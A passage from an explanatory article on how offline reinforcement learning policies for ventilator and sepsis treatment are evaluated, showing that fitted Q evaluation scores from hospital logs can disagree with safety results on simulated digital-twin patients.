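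The failure rates are useful for comparing policies but can't be read as accident rates. A car that failed in 2.81% of 10-second segments would fail about every six minutes. The reward also wouldn't discourage the tailgater, since it doesn't penalize following a tractor at 3 metres at any speed.

### Why the same log cannot certify the policy

Hospitals usually have no simulator to replay their patients in, so most clinical studies rely on FQE. For each record, FQE trains its network toward

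target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the setting the new policy would choose next. If doctors rarely chose that setting for such a patient, the value is an extrapolation, just as it was in training.

If a policy agrees with the doctor in half of the windows, independently each time, the chance that all 18 of a patient's decisions match is one in 262,144. The ConformalDQN test set has 5,854 patients, so it would almost certainly contain nobody whom doctors treated throughout as the policy would have. FQE also can't correct for confounding. In the invented hospital above, it would report 87% survival for the policy that achieves 80%.

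In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates on 98 digital twins. These are simulated patients based on a model of the heart and lungs and calibrated with data from a hospital in Aachen. They trained policies on data from 11,585 patients in the MIMIC databases. A policy met the safety limits if it kept blood oxygen high enough, carbon dioxide low enough, and peak airway pressure at or below 35 cmH2O.

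| Policy | FQE score | Safety limits met on the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| DDQN | left out after overestimating | 22.5% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| Conservative Q-learning (DeepVent) | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

Apart from T-CQL, the policies with FQE scores rank in the reverse order on the twins. DeepVent's method had a much better FQE score than the clinicians but met the safety limits less often. The regularized learners beat DDQN, so staying close to the logged data helped, but two of the three did worse than the clinicians.

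T-CQL, Yu and colleagues' own method, uses a patient's recent history and strengthens the conservative penalty where the network's estimates seem uncertain. Its reward includes driving pressure, a measure linked to lung injury, and its settings were the closest to the MIMIC clinicians'. Judging by the percentages, T-CQL met the limits for four more simulated patients than the clinicians did (47 versus 43), but it still failed to meet them for more than half. The Aachen doctors often used a higher PEEP, between 9 and 13, while T-CQL favored 5 to 10, so how closely T-CQL matches clinicians depends on which hospital's records are used.

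Yousuf and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off within the log. By FQE, their clinicians scored −8.83, the policy closest to the clinicians −6.90, conservative Q-learning −5.42, and the policy furthest from the clinicians −3.02. The highest estimate therefore belongs to the policy with the least support in the log, where they warn that FQE can overestimate. They also removed every combination of settings that never occurred in the log, leaving 1,870 of 26,880, but say that a policy may still propose unsafe actions that did occur.

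Recent clinical work is still largely retrospective. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* (2025), a review, describes EZ-Vent, a ventilator policy trained on more than 26,000 cases. Its predicted benefit also comes from held-out records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a conservative Q-learning policy for steroid doses on MIMIC-IV and validated it on eICU. Testing on a second database can reveal habits peculiar to one hospital, but doctors in that database also treated sicker patients differently, so severity of illness can still bias the results.

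In 2025, Yousuf and colleagues announced a prospective test, which would follow new patients at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland starting later that year. They said randomized trials would also be needed to confirm any benefit. Their system only recommends settings, and the doctor decides. Kondrup and colleagues expected that arrangement to pose practically no risk to patients and to lead naturally to full automation. Yousuf and colleagues are more cautious, because a recommendation can bias the doctor who is supposed to check it.
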